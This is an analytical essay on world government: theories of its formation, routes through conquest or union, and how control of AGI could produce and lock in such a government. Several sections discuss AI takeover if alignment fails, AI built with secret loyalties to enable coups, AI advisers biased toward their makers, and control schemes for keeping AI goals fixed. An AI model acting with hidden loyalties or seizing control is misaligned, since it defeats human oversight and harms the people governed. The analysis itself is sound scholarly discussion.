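- **Realists** think that states without a common authority put security first. In 1947 the realist James Burnham argued that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire that monopolized them. Nearly eighty years later, neither has happened. Daniel Deudney, a more recent realist, favors a federal arrangement in which several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons.
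- **Constructivists** emphasize ideas and identities. Here the working paper relies on Wendt.
- **Liberals** emphasize trade, institutions and democracy. They argue that trade makes war more expensive, that states find it easier to keep existing institutions than to negotiate new ones, and that democracies rarely fight each other. They expect a union of states so closely connected that war becomes virtually impossible, as in the European Union.

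Only Wendt's version is clearly a world government. Deudney designed his arrangement to prevent anyone from concentrating power, and it might control little besides weapons. A worldwide union on the European model could have common courts and rules while its members kept their armies and their right to leave. Neither would necessarily be able to impose a decision on the United States or China. Jebari and Adler treat the versions as roughly equivalent, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent war, but the differences are crucial for anyone worried about a government that nobody can remove.

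The agreement among the schools is weaker evidence than it appears, because each explains states' behavior differently and many of their members reject the conclusion. John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, argues that international institutions merely reflect the interests of powerful states, and that oceans prevent any state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks have made oceans less of a barrier. They leave liberal theorists to answer the argument about institutions, although it is the more serious objection to a peaceful union.

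Some researchers expect a world system within a few centuries rather than a few millennia. Their evidence is that trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022, while international treaties and courts multiplied. Alesina and colleagues suggest that growing trade may have nearly the opposite effect, because it allows small states to remain separate. Both could be right if many small states follow common rules, forming a world system without a world government.

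### Routes to a world government

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes more concretely how a world government might form. He is interested in one partly as a way to keep competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody wants. Leaving aside control of AGI, he gives one largely voluntary route and several ways conquest might become possible.

In a voluntary union, the elites of many countries would hand power to global bodies until those bodies could impose their decisions by force. Assadi already sees some convergence, for instance in the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries. But countries can copy each other's laws without sharing a government. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from those it believes are building weapons, but it has no forces to stop them. Assadi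 finds it much easier to imagine nearly all countries joining a union than all of them. A holdout with nuclear weapons would matter, though a few small ones might not.

A new ideology or religion might overcome this reluctance. In AD 600, someone asking whether one state would come to rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires, and would have missed the rise of Islam. Assadi's example is a good reason not to dismiss union merely because no present movement could bring it about, but it is much weaker evidence that union will happen. The caliphate covered only about 8% of the world's land at its height, and the medieval Christians and twentieth-century communists who hoped for a world state did not get one.

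Conquest might become possible if one country's economy grew far faster than the rest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take China or the United States from about 15% to 95%. But Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, which today would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. Reaching 95% would require a 108-fold increase. Other countries would also have to be slow to copy whatever caused the growth. Even with its lead, Britain never came close to ruling the world, and its empire covered at most about a quarter of the world's land.

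The history of dominant states offers only limited support for this route. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* describes a long pattern in which the leading state became larger relative to the whole system. That pattern now seems to have stalled, because no existing state is large enough to replace the United States.

Stagnation could produce the same imbalance more slowly. If a country with 15% of world output grew by 2% a year while all the others stood still, it would reach 95% after nearly 240 years. A coalition that started with half would need about 150 years. Economic stagnation has been normal for most of history, and Assadi mentions the "middle-income trap", in which developing economies stop catching up with rich ones, as a possible cause. But the losing side alone would have to stagnate for generations while its rivals showed that growth was possible.

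Nuclear weapons might protect even a very poor country. Assadi thinks a nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of world output could have significant leverage over one with 95%. North Korea already has far more influence than its economy alone would give it. To conquer such a country, an attacker would have to be willing to lose some of its own cities or be able to protect them.

A change in military technology could remove that protection without any large change in wealth. If only one nuclear power could block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the world by threatening everyone else with its own missiles. The defense would have to be almost perfect and also stop bombs that arrived by ship or truck. Rivals who saw it coming might copy it, find a way around it, or attack before it was ready. If every country could block nuclear weapons, the one with the strongest conventional forces might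 be able to conquer the others, but they would have good reason to unite against it.

Carneiro, speaking two years after the invasion of Iraq, noted that overwhelming a country is very different from pacifying it and building a new state there. A world conqueror would have to do both almost everywhere after winning the war, or persuade many countries to submit without a fight. Assadi thinks a mixture of consent and force is more likely than either alone. This seems right, because a dominant alliance that most countries had joined willingly would have far fewer left to coerce.

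### International institutions in 2025 and 2026

The international institutions from which a voluntary union might grow have recently weakened. In January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. In January 2026 it said it would leave dozens of other international bodies. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger said in September 2025 that they would leave the International Criminal Court, which Jebari and Adler cite as evidence of growing global governance. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and still could not hear cases in 2025.

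A great power can leave these bodies when it chooses, and the remaining members cannot stop it. In 2003 Wendt described American resistance to binding commitments as an obstacle, and that resistance has since grown. A world government formed by consent therefore looks very unlikely within the next few decades.

The recent record is much weaker evidence about the next several centuries. On Taagepera's curve, the effective number of states by area falls by only about 9% in fifty years, but the actual figure more than doubled in the seventy years after 1925. Swings that large would hide whether the long-term trend was continuing. For the same reason, the fifty years of growing trade and institutions before the recent withdrawals are too short to establish that the world will unite within a few centuries.

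Cooperation can also recover quickly. France and West Germany agreed to pool their coal and steel industries in 1951, only six years after the Second World War. As Wendt notes, states tried to build systems of collective security after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, so the collapse of today's institutions might eventually lead to stronger ones. But another war between great powers could be a nuclear war that left few functioning states to unite.

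## How control of advanced AI could become world government

Advanced AI could produce a world government far sooner than treaties or ordinary conquest could, and without the agreement of most states. *AGI and World Government*, a work in progress that Forethought published in January 2026, argues that the first project to build AGI might become the world's government without intending to. A small group could also use AI to take over one country and try to extend its rule from there.

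### From an AI project to a world government

Forethought's argument has three steps:

1. **The project decides whom its AI obeys.** Developers train an advanced AI to follow a written statement of how it should behave, often called a constitution or model specification. Someone has to write it, settle what it leaves unclear and approve changes. The obvious candidate is the project's own governing board, which would then control the AGI and every later system the project built.
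2. **Rapid self-improvement gives the project a decisive strategic advantage.** An AGI that can do AI research can help build a better AI, which speeds up the research again. This feedback, known as an intelligence explosion, could quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Forethought thinks the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, stop anyone else from building superintelligence, and claim the resources of space.
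3. **The project decides what happens to everyone else.** It could give its power away, for instance by publishing the AI for anyone to run or by handing it to political leaders. But nobody could make it do so.

The board might not get complete obedience from the AI. Engineers could secretly train it to serve someone else, a government could dictate part of its constitution, or the developers could train it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. The argument holds only if the board could later remove any such limits and retrain the AI. Otherwise, the AI might run the project's factories but refuse to disarm Russia.

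A project that reached the third step might also decline to govern. If it only prevented others from building superintelligence, it would resemble the borderline case of a state that stops all others from arming and otherwise leaves them alone. But it would still need inspectors or surveillance in every country and the means to punish anyone who resisted, so it would probably end up governing much more than AI.

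### What would break the argument

Forethought assumes that developers can align an AI, meaning they can make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. If they fail, the board does not control the superintelligence, and the AI probably takes over. If the failures show up early, the project might instead be too wary of its own AI to give it an army.

Progress also has to be fast. At an ordinary pace of research, a six-month lead over rivals is a modest commercial advantage. If AI research sped up twentyfold, the same lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress. The rivals might have their own intelligence explosion six months later, so the leader might have only that long to disarm or stop them. Experts disagree about whether to expect such a speedup. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, says that some observers expect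 a rapid acceleration, while others see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software.

A short burst of progress would not be enough, because rivals would catch up if the leader's improvements ran out soon after AGI. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) raises the possibility that important abilities such as persuasion and AI research itself have a low ceiling.

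Finally, the intelligence explosion has to be concentrated in one project. A project that needed a new generation of chips every year would depend on chipmakers and the governments that regulate them, any of which could demand a share of control. It could avoid this if it were able to improve its AI using only the chips and power stations it already had.

### A company, a government or a coalition

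Forethought considers three possible builders and thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world. The company's own government has far more force from the start. It can monitor the company and, once the company is clearly becoming very powerful, take it over or threaten to. Forethought therefore expects a private project to become a government project anyway, but one that officials set up hastily and without other countries. This reasoning depends on officials noticing in time. A company that could hide its progress, or whose AI already ran the army's computers, might be much harder to take over.

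A government's own AI project has no authority above it, so only other countries can check it from outside. Forethought suggests that they could threaten war, or withhold components needed to make advanced chips, unless the leading country shared its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the AI.

Both threats would work best early. Cutting off chip components would not affect chips already in the leader's data centers, so it would hurt a project with years of building ahead much more than one a few months from superintelligence. A threat of war is credible only while the leader cannot disarm the country making it. Sharing the weights once might not restore the balance for long, since the leader could soon have a better model. Other countries would need to keep receiving new versions and have enough computing power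 to run them.

The countries with the most control over chip components are mostly American allies. Forethought lists the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea as critical to the supply chain. The United States could bring them into its project, and a rival such as Russia would then have to rely mainly on threats of war.

A coalition of governments is the hardest of the three to stop. It would have more military power than any one member, might control the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer hostile countries outside. But it is less likely to become a dictatorship. Forethought illustrates why with a rough model in which any democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions, and *n* leaders would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic. The chance that all *n* have such ambitions is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four leaders.

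That figure is too optimistic. It depends on the leaders' ambitions being independent, but an authoritarian movement can win power in several democracies at once. It also depends on no member being able to take over the project alone. If one country held the data centers and had by far the largest army, its leader might not need the others, and the risk would be back near 20%. The model does support the weaker conclusion that a coalition is safer than a single government if each member has a veto that the others cannot simply override.

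### Seizing power inside one country

World rule could also begin with a coup in one country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many soldiers and officials to help, or at least to stand aside. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives three reasons why AI might remove that need, even in established democracies. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopted. And a few people could have sole access to AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. The paper names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as those most likely to attempt a coup.

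Hadshar adds that a country with a large lead in hacking could disable another country's military AI or turn it against its owners. A small force might be enough, because a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. But militaries can refuse to deploy AI systems that answer to one person. Hadshar hopes they will be cautious, though competition with a foreign power could lead them to take the risk.

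Economic change could concentrate power more gradually. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, since citizens do the work and pay the taxes. If AI did most of the work and a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have more reason to please the companies. People might also rely on AI advisers that were subtly biased toward the companies that built them, and so fail to notice the shift in power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a version with no coup, in which elections continue and voters get richer while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

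None of this would amount to a world government. Hadshar points out that no institution today makes all the important decisions, so controlling one institution could still be a long way from controlling everything. A group that seized the American government would still face Russia and China, which have nuclear weapons. To rule the world, it would have to pull far ahead of foreign AI projects, overcome their nuclear deterrents, and prevent anyone from catching up later. It would then have to govern the countries it had subdued, or at least make them obey. The coup might also set the group back, because allies could stop supplying chip components and researchers could leave.

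Hadshar considers whether the group could outgrow everyone else instead of fighting, much as Assadi imagines a country doing after a new industrial revolution. No country has more than about a quarter of world output, and no company has as much as 1%. To reach 99%, a country that started with a quarter would have to double its output relative to the rest of the world a little more than eight times. A company that started with 1% would have to grow nearly 10,000-fold on the same measure, or about thirteen doublings. Even if a country's economy doubled every year while all the others stood still, its rivals would have most of a decade to copy the technology, steal it or go to war. Outgrowing the world therefore looks much less likely than a short period of military superiority, unless the leader can keep its technology to itself.

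The two stages could come in the opposite order. An elected government or a coalition might gain control of the world first, and a small group might then seize control of that government or coalition. The group would then face no foreign rivals.

### The conditions in late 2026

The leading AI companies have similarly capable models, at least among those they show the public. On September 30, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model a score of 53 on an index of AI ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal Bench 4, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 64%, 59% and 57%.

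Leads have also been short. Google's previous model of the same class, released more than seven months earlier, scored only 30 on the index. During 2026 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, wrote that Google's chances of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero", but Google caught up within the year. This evidence against a concentrated explosion is weaker than it looks, because a company could keep its best AI off the market and use it for research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies already have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones.

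The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is stronger than it was a year ago, though companies' reports differ. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work while humans remained involved. On November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve themselves had been a major factor in the company's recent progress. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran without people.

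Both statements can be true. AI could be doing a large share of the research while the research gets harder, so overall progress continues at its usual rate. Faster releases also do not necessarily mean faster growth in ability. But the report probably deserves more weight as a measurement of Google in October, because it was a formal safety assessment, while the interview was a chief executive's account of his own company's success.

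METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic, where it had staff for eleven weeks from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

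Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder as models improve. Still, the acceleration surprised some informed forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Results from public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, and the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. If that pattern continues, governments that watch only public releases could miss the early part of an intelligence explosion.

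Doubling the pace of progress is still far from the explosion that Forethought describes. If one company kept up that pace for a year while its rivals advanced at the old rate, it would gain one extra year of progress. That would be a large commercial lead, but probably nowhere near enough to disarm a nuclear power. The lead would likely be smaller in practice, because rivals use AI in their research too. More worryingly, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

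Government control over releases would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a developer could still use an unreleased model for its own research. Blocking the release would also leave everyone else further behind the developer. To keep a company from ruling, a government would therefore have to know about the company's internal work and be able to control it. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for companies to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

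### How far the two risks share a cause

Forethought's scenario and one common account of AI takeover both begin when a single project's AI improves so fast that nobody outside can stop it. The people in charge can then rule the world if the AI obeys them; otherwise, the AI can. Anything that makes such sudden, concentrated progress less likely therefore reduces both risks. Better alignment makes AI takeover less likely, but on its own it also makes the AI a more reliable tool for whoever controls it. Some alignment work avoids this problem. Hadshar notes that audits for hidden goals could catch both an AI with aims of its own and one that secretly serves its company's chief executive.

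An attempt to seize power with AI could also turn into an AI takeover, because the people attempting it would have to give the AI weapons and remove many of the humans who might notice it misbehaving. If they feared that the AI would turn on them, they might not try, so doubts about alignment provide some protection against coups.

A reader who commented on Forethought's note argued that even obedient superintelligence leads to AI takeover. On this view, human rulers would have to stop being human to match their AI's intelligence, and an AI that prevented this to preserve human rule would be the real ruler. The objection is strong once nobody can change the AI's instructions. But a board that can still retrain its AI or shut it down remains in charge, even if the AI is far more intelligent than the board's members.

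The causes of world government and AI takeover differ most when several companies' AI systems remain about equally capable. No single project could then dominate the rest, so world government could not arise in the way Forethought describes, at least for a time. AI takeover would still be possible, because all the companies might have built AI with the same flaws, and those systems could gain control together or gradually. The close scores of late 2026 are therefore more reassuring about world government than about AI takeover.

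World government could also arise without AI, for example through the slow growth of states and the merging of cultures on which Hanson bases his forecast. Those trends are unlikely to unite the world in the next few decades, and most of the risk in that period probably comes from AI. They could matter much more over thousands of years, even if no one wins the current competition to build AGI.

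## Whether a world government could last

A world government would by definition have no foreign enemies to defeat it. Caplan argues that having no rivals would also protect it from reformers at the top, because its officials would have no better country to compare it with. Revolt and decay would be harder to avoid, and to survive them for millions of years, the government would probably have to replace its human officials with obedient AI.

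### Successors and freer rivals

Totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China ended after changes of leader, not revolutions. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan describes how Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave laborers and let the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn publish some of his work. This demoralized loyal communists at home and abroad, since even the party now regarded Stalin as a tyrant. Khrushchev's colleagues eventually removed him and suppressed discussion of the party's mistakes. As they aged, they had more and more trouble finding a reliable veteran of Stalin's time to lead them. In 1985 they appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union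 broke up in 1991.

China changed faster. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle, returned most farming to private hands in practice, and made Maoist ideology much less important in daily life.

Caplan argues that totalitarian rule ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders would not keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects the explanation that these systems changed because they did not work, since both were most secure when they performed worst. Stalin and Mao stayed firmly in power while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks both regimes could have tried much harder to keep such leaders from taking power. The Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have killed every official he suspected of favoring capitalism, including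 Deng.

Caplan's main explanation for the leaders' loss of faith is that freer countries existed alongside theirs, and people there were obviously richer and happier. Totalitarian governments limited contact with foreigners, but news got in anyway, and senior officials were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves. A regime that cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, would probably last a few generations longer. But it could no longer borrow ideas from abroad, and it might fall so far behind that foreign countries could remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A regime needs contact with its rivals to keep up with them, but that contact undermines the loyalty of its future leaders.

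A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid any change that might weaken the regime". When he summarized the chapter on Econlib (2005), an economics website, he said the danger came down to political movement toward world government and technology that helps solve the problem of succession.

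The argument rests on very few cases. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation, because the events in each country were so closely connected. Something besides rivalry with the West could also explain why Stalin's and Mao's successors became milder. Both dictators had killed and imprisoned members of their own parties, so the survivors had a selfish reason to want a less murderous leader. Officials of a world government would have the same reason, even if they had never seen a freer country. They might also know from history that people had once lived differently, unless the government had destroyed or falsified the records.

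Caplan's dilemma applies much less to governments that are merely authoritarian. Many of them provide reasonable prosperity, so their officials can travel abroad without becoming badly demoralized. Caplan notes that authoritarianism has historically been quite durable and is arguably still the most common form of government, though individual regimes may not last, since one dictator often overthrows another. A reader of his summary on Econlib pointed out that democracies handle succession better because they replace their leaders routinely. A world democracy would therefore gain less than a world tyranny from having no rivals, but it might be more likely to survive for other reasons.

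Technology might solve a tyranny's succession problem. Caplan does not think better surveillance of the public would make much difference, because after Stalin the Soviet government kept a whole country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to the regime came from secret skeptics within the party. Future rulers might use brain scans to identify such skeptics, or genetic tests to exclude people with a tendency toward independent thought. Rulers might also avoid the need for a successor by living much longer. Caplan thinks that if medicine could have kept Stalin and Mao in peak condition forever, they would probably still be in power.

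Some evidence suggests that longer lives would matter less than this. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which ending aging would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power before they would die of old age. But the average may be a poor guide to rulers like Stalin and Mao, who faced no serious internal threats for decades. For a ruler that secure, death might be the main limit on how long the regime lasts.

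### Revolt and secession

A world government would have some advantages against rebels. No foreign country could arm them or give them refuge, and the government could send troops from anywhere in the world. These advantages would matter only if the troops obeyed. *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes rebellions that soldiers or security forces join, or at least allow, from those that succeed against a loyal army. Having no rivals would do little to prevent a rebellion that began within the army.

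Without outside rivals, a world government could find its population harder to hold together. In Orwell's *1984*, the three great powers help one another survive by staying at war, since fear of the enemy keeps their people committed. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* adds that a larger government has to rule more varied places and cultures, which makes agreement harder and could lead to armed rebellion. When outside competition weakens, politicians can also spend more effort fighting each other and winning a bigger share of public money for their supporters.

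Secession would be especially dangerous to a world government, because the breakaway region would become a foreign rival where there had been none. Caplan argues that in a world of a few totalitarian states, the more independent countries there are, the greater the chance that one becomes freer and makes the others look bad. The same reasoning applies to a single world state, which would have to keep preventing new rivals from forming even after it had united the world.

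A breakaway region would at first face the world government's army alone, so secession would probably work only if many regions left together or the army split. Both are plausible. The Soviet Union broke up along the borders of its own republics, and a world government that grew out of today's countries would have similar borders to split along. It could redraw those borders and move people until the old nations disappeared, but trying to do so might well provoke the revolts it was meant to prevent.

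### Decay from within

Kant expected a universal despotism to end in anarchy because he thought laws lose force as the territory they cover grows. He also thought differences of language and religion would keep dividing peoples. He therefore preferred separate states to a universal monarchy, despite the danger of war between those states. He hoped lasting peace would come from a balance among vigorous, competing states, because he thought a despot could create peace only by weakening everyone.

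The argument about size has become less persuasive. When Kant was writing in the 1790s, an order to a distant colony could take months to arrive, but a message now takes less than a second. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that China's government already administers close to a fifth of the world's people, and sees no fundamental barrier to governing everyone. If cultures continue to merge as Hanson expects, differences of language and religion will also become less of an obstacle.

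Kant's suspicion that despotism weakens itself does not depend on distance, and Caplan describes one way it could happen. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report problems, because warning of a disaster looks like dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government would not face invasion, but it could miss the signs of a famine, an epidemic or a conspiracy in its own army. But Caplan also thinks totalitarian governments can be better than others at handling the disasters they do take seriously, especially when the solution is to concentrate resources on one task, as Stalin did to build nuclear weapons.

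Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* compares governments with other complicated systems, many of which decay as they age. When programmers adapt large software systems to new machines and customers, each change tends to connect parts that used to be separate. Later changes become more expensive, until writing a new program from scratch is cheaper. Legal codes also become more tangled over time, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires have consistently risen and fallen. By contrast, industries with many competing firms seem to keep innovating. Hanson leaves open which of these a world government would resemble, but a single organization with no competitors looks more like an aging firm than a competitive industry.

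Decay of this kind does not necessarily bring a government down. A company discards old software because it can get something better, and a badly run firm loses its customers to other firms. A world government could become rigid and incompetent and still stay in power because there was nothing to replace it. But it would still have to collect taxes, pay its soldiers and supply its cities with food, and if it became unable to do these things, it would fall even without a rival. The cultural drift that Hanson describes could slowly make it unable to do them.

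### How long governments have lasted

The best evidence about the lifespans of states comes from before the modern era. Marten Scheffer and colleagues found in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) that a state's risk of ending rose over about its first two centuries and then leveled off, which allowed a few states to survive for millennia. They analyzed 324 states over five thousand years and found similar patterns in Europe, China and the early civilizations of the Americas, according to Washington State University, where one of the researchers works. Over the past two thousand years, no Chinese dynasty lasted much longer than 300 years. The immediate causes of collapse included conquests, coups, droughts and earthquakes, but the researchers think slower internal changes, such as growing inequality and environmental damage, made states more vulnerable to them.

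These figures may overstate how long states last. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* warns that historical datasets can include too many long-lived states, since short-lived ones are easier to miss. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were shorter-lived than the Chinese dynasties. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years. The Soviet Union lasted about seventy, and its government was much less brutal in the second half of that period.

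A government's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has not ended already. If the rate stays constant at *h*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. A government has an even chance of surviving that long if its rate is about 0.693/*t*, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A constant rate is a simplification, but it roughly fits older states, whose risk stopped rising. Hanson cites a similar finding for firms, whose death rate does not seem to depend on their age.

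The table shows the rates needed for several lifespans. It starts from a hypothetical government with an even chance of lasting 200 years, a fairly typical lifespan for a successful dynasty.

| Even chance of lasting | Yearly failure rate | Reduction in risk from the 200-year government |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 0.35%, or 1 in 290 | none |
| 1,000 years | 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400 | 80% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million | 99.98% |
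| 500 million years | 1.4 in a billion, or 1 in 720 million | 99.99996% |

Even the thousand-year government would be unusually stable. If Chinese dynasties had faced a constant yearly risk of 0.07%, about four in five would have lasted more than 300 years. To be that stable, a world government would have to eliminate 80% of the starting risk. This is plausible, because conquest by outsiders may have accounted for a large part of that risk. If Caplan is right that comparisons with foreign countries also caused most of the failures of succession, having no rivals might be enough to reduce the risk that much.

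A government could not plausibly last half a billion years just because it had no rivals. Suppose that rivals caused 99% of the risk to the 200-year government, and that uniting the world removed all of it. The government would still have only an even chance of lasting 20,000 years. For an even chance of lasting half a billion, all the other causes together could make up no more than one part in 2.5 million of the original risk. Coups, civil wars and droughts have ended far too many states for that to be true. A world government might even make some of these, such as civil war, more likely.

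To last as long as Hanson's argument requires, a world government would therefore have to protect itself against nearly every cause of failure, which no human institution has come close to doing.

### How AGI could preserve a government

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make such protection possible if people invested enough in it, but says little about how likely anyone is to try. The paper considers a hypothetical institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. The institution would have to do three things.

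1. **Preserve its goals.** Written rules leave later generations to guess how they apply to situations the writers never imagined. An AGI that had learned the founders' goals in detail could judge new situations as they would have, and so could a computer emulation of a founder's brain. Computers can store either almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagrees with the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong at a particular point, the majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. This works only if errors occur independently, so the government would store the copies far apart, where a single earthquake could not destroy them all.
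2. **Carry them out without human officials.** Governments now depend on people who have desires of their own and who eventually die. AGI systems could command the army, run the power stations and administer the law. If they shared the government's goals, no general could stage a coup and no reformer could inherit power. Developers would first have to solve the alignment problem, but they would need only a relatively simple solution. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and a government without competitors could use slow and expensive methods to check it.
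3. **Prevent disruption.** The government could build far more loyal AI systems than there were people who opposed it. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power comparable to a human brain's, and the price of computing has fallen for decades. Having an AI watch every person all the time could therefore become affordable. The government might need only to stop people from acquiring powerful weapons or leaving for space. Asteroids and large volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills crops, but AI systems could get through those years on nuclear power.

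According to *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, a government with AGI could in effect consult James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the US Constitution, whereas Supreme Court judges now have to interpret what the founders wrote. MacAskill also describes a much worse possibility, in which a ruler like Stalin fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The ruler might not need to watch the population, because most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their designers could make them sincerely prefer the regime.

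*AGI and Lock-in* presents its arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid. It expresses less certainty that developers could align AGI, or that aligned systems would keep the same goals, because it cannot show that it covers every way goals might change.

They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could avoid new problems by stopping all change. Lasting for billions or trillions of years would require space travel and therefore more technological progress. Leaving aside possible encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a stable society could last a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust.

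They name three things that could end even a well-designed institution. It might encounter more powerful aliens, though probably not for billions of years, but Hanson expects a first encounter in roughly a billion. Usable energy will eventually run out, and the universe might change in ways that physicists cannot yet predict. None of these can be relied on to end a world government within the next half a billion years.

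### Whether its goals would stay the same

Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last more or less forever, yet their values often change greatly, and individual people change their values too. Software can also last indefinitely, but programmers keep changing what it does, and it consistently rots. Some researchers expect an AGI to store its values in a separate part of its mind, where learning would not affect them, but Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt this.

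*AGI and Lock-in* takes the same problem seriously. People seem to store their values across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AGI systems did the same, learning new facts could gradually change what they wanted. The paper therefore proposes safeguards that would work even if individual systems drifted:

- The government could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it had thoroughly tested.
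- For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the relevant facts in different orders, and compare their conclusions.
- Copies that had learned less about the world could supervise those that needed to learn more, and stop them from doing anything catastrophic.
- If an argument or discovery repeatedly led systems to change their goals, the government could keep it away from them. In the extreme case, it could ban philosophy or halt all technological and social change.

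These proposals answer part of Hanson's objection. A firm changes partly because new people join it and its customers want different things, and no firm can bring back its original founders whenever there is a dispute. Software rots because people keep modifying it to suit a changing world, but an exact copy of an old program will behave as it always did on the same kind of machine with the same inputs. Hanson's examples are good evidence that an institution can last a long time without keeping its values, but weaker evidence that an institution would lose its values even if it put enormous effort into preventing change.

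A more serious problem is that copies of the same AI would share the same flaws. Majority voting removes random errors that affect a few copies, but not errors they all make because the same argument misleads them or their original training handled a situation badly. Fresh copies would also need an account of everything important that had happened since their training. After a million years this account would be long, and whatever system prepared it could influence their decision. Using several accounts would help, but systems with the same blind spot might leave out the same thing.

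The government could test its systems in simulations of coups and other emergencies, but it would still have trouble establishing that their yearly risk of failure was as low as one in 720 million. A simulation can reveal only the problems that arise in it, and designers who shared the AI's blind spots might not think to include situations that would expose those blind spots. Halting all change would make surprises rarer but leave the government less able to deal with natural ones. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that a civilization that stopped developing too early might be unable to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable.

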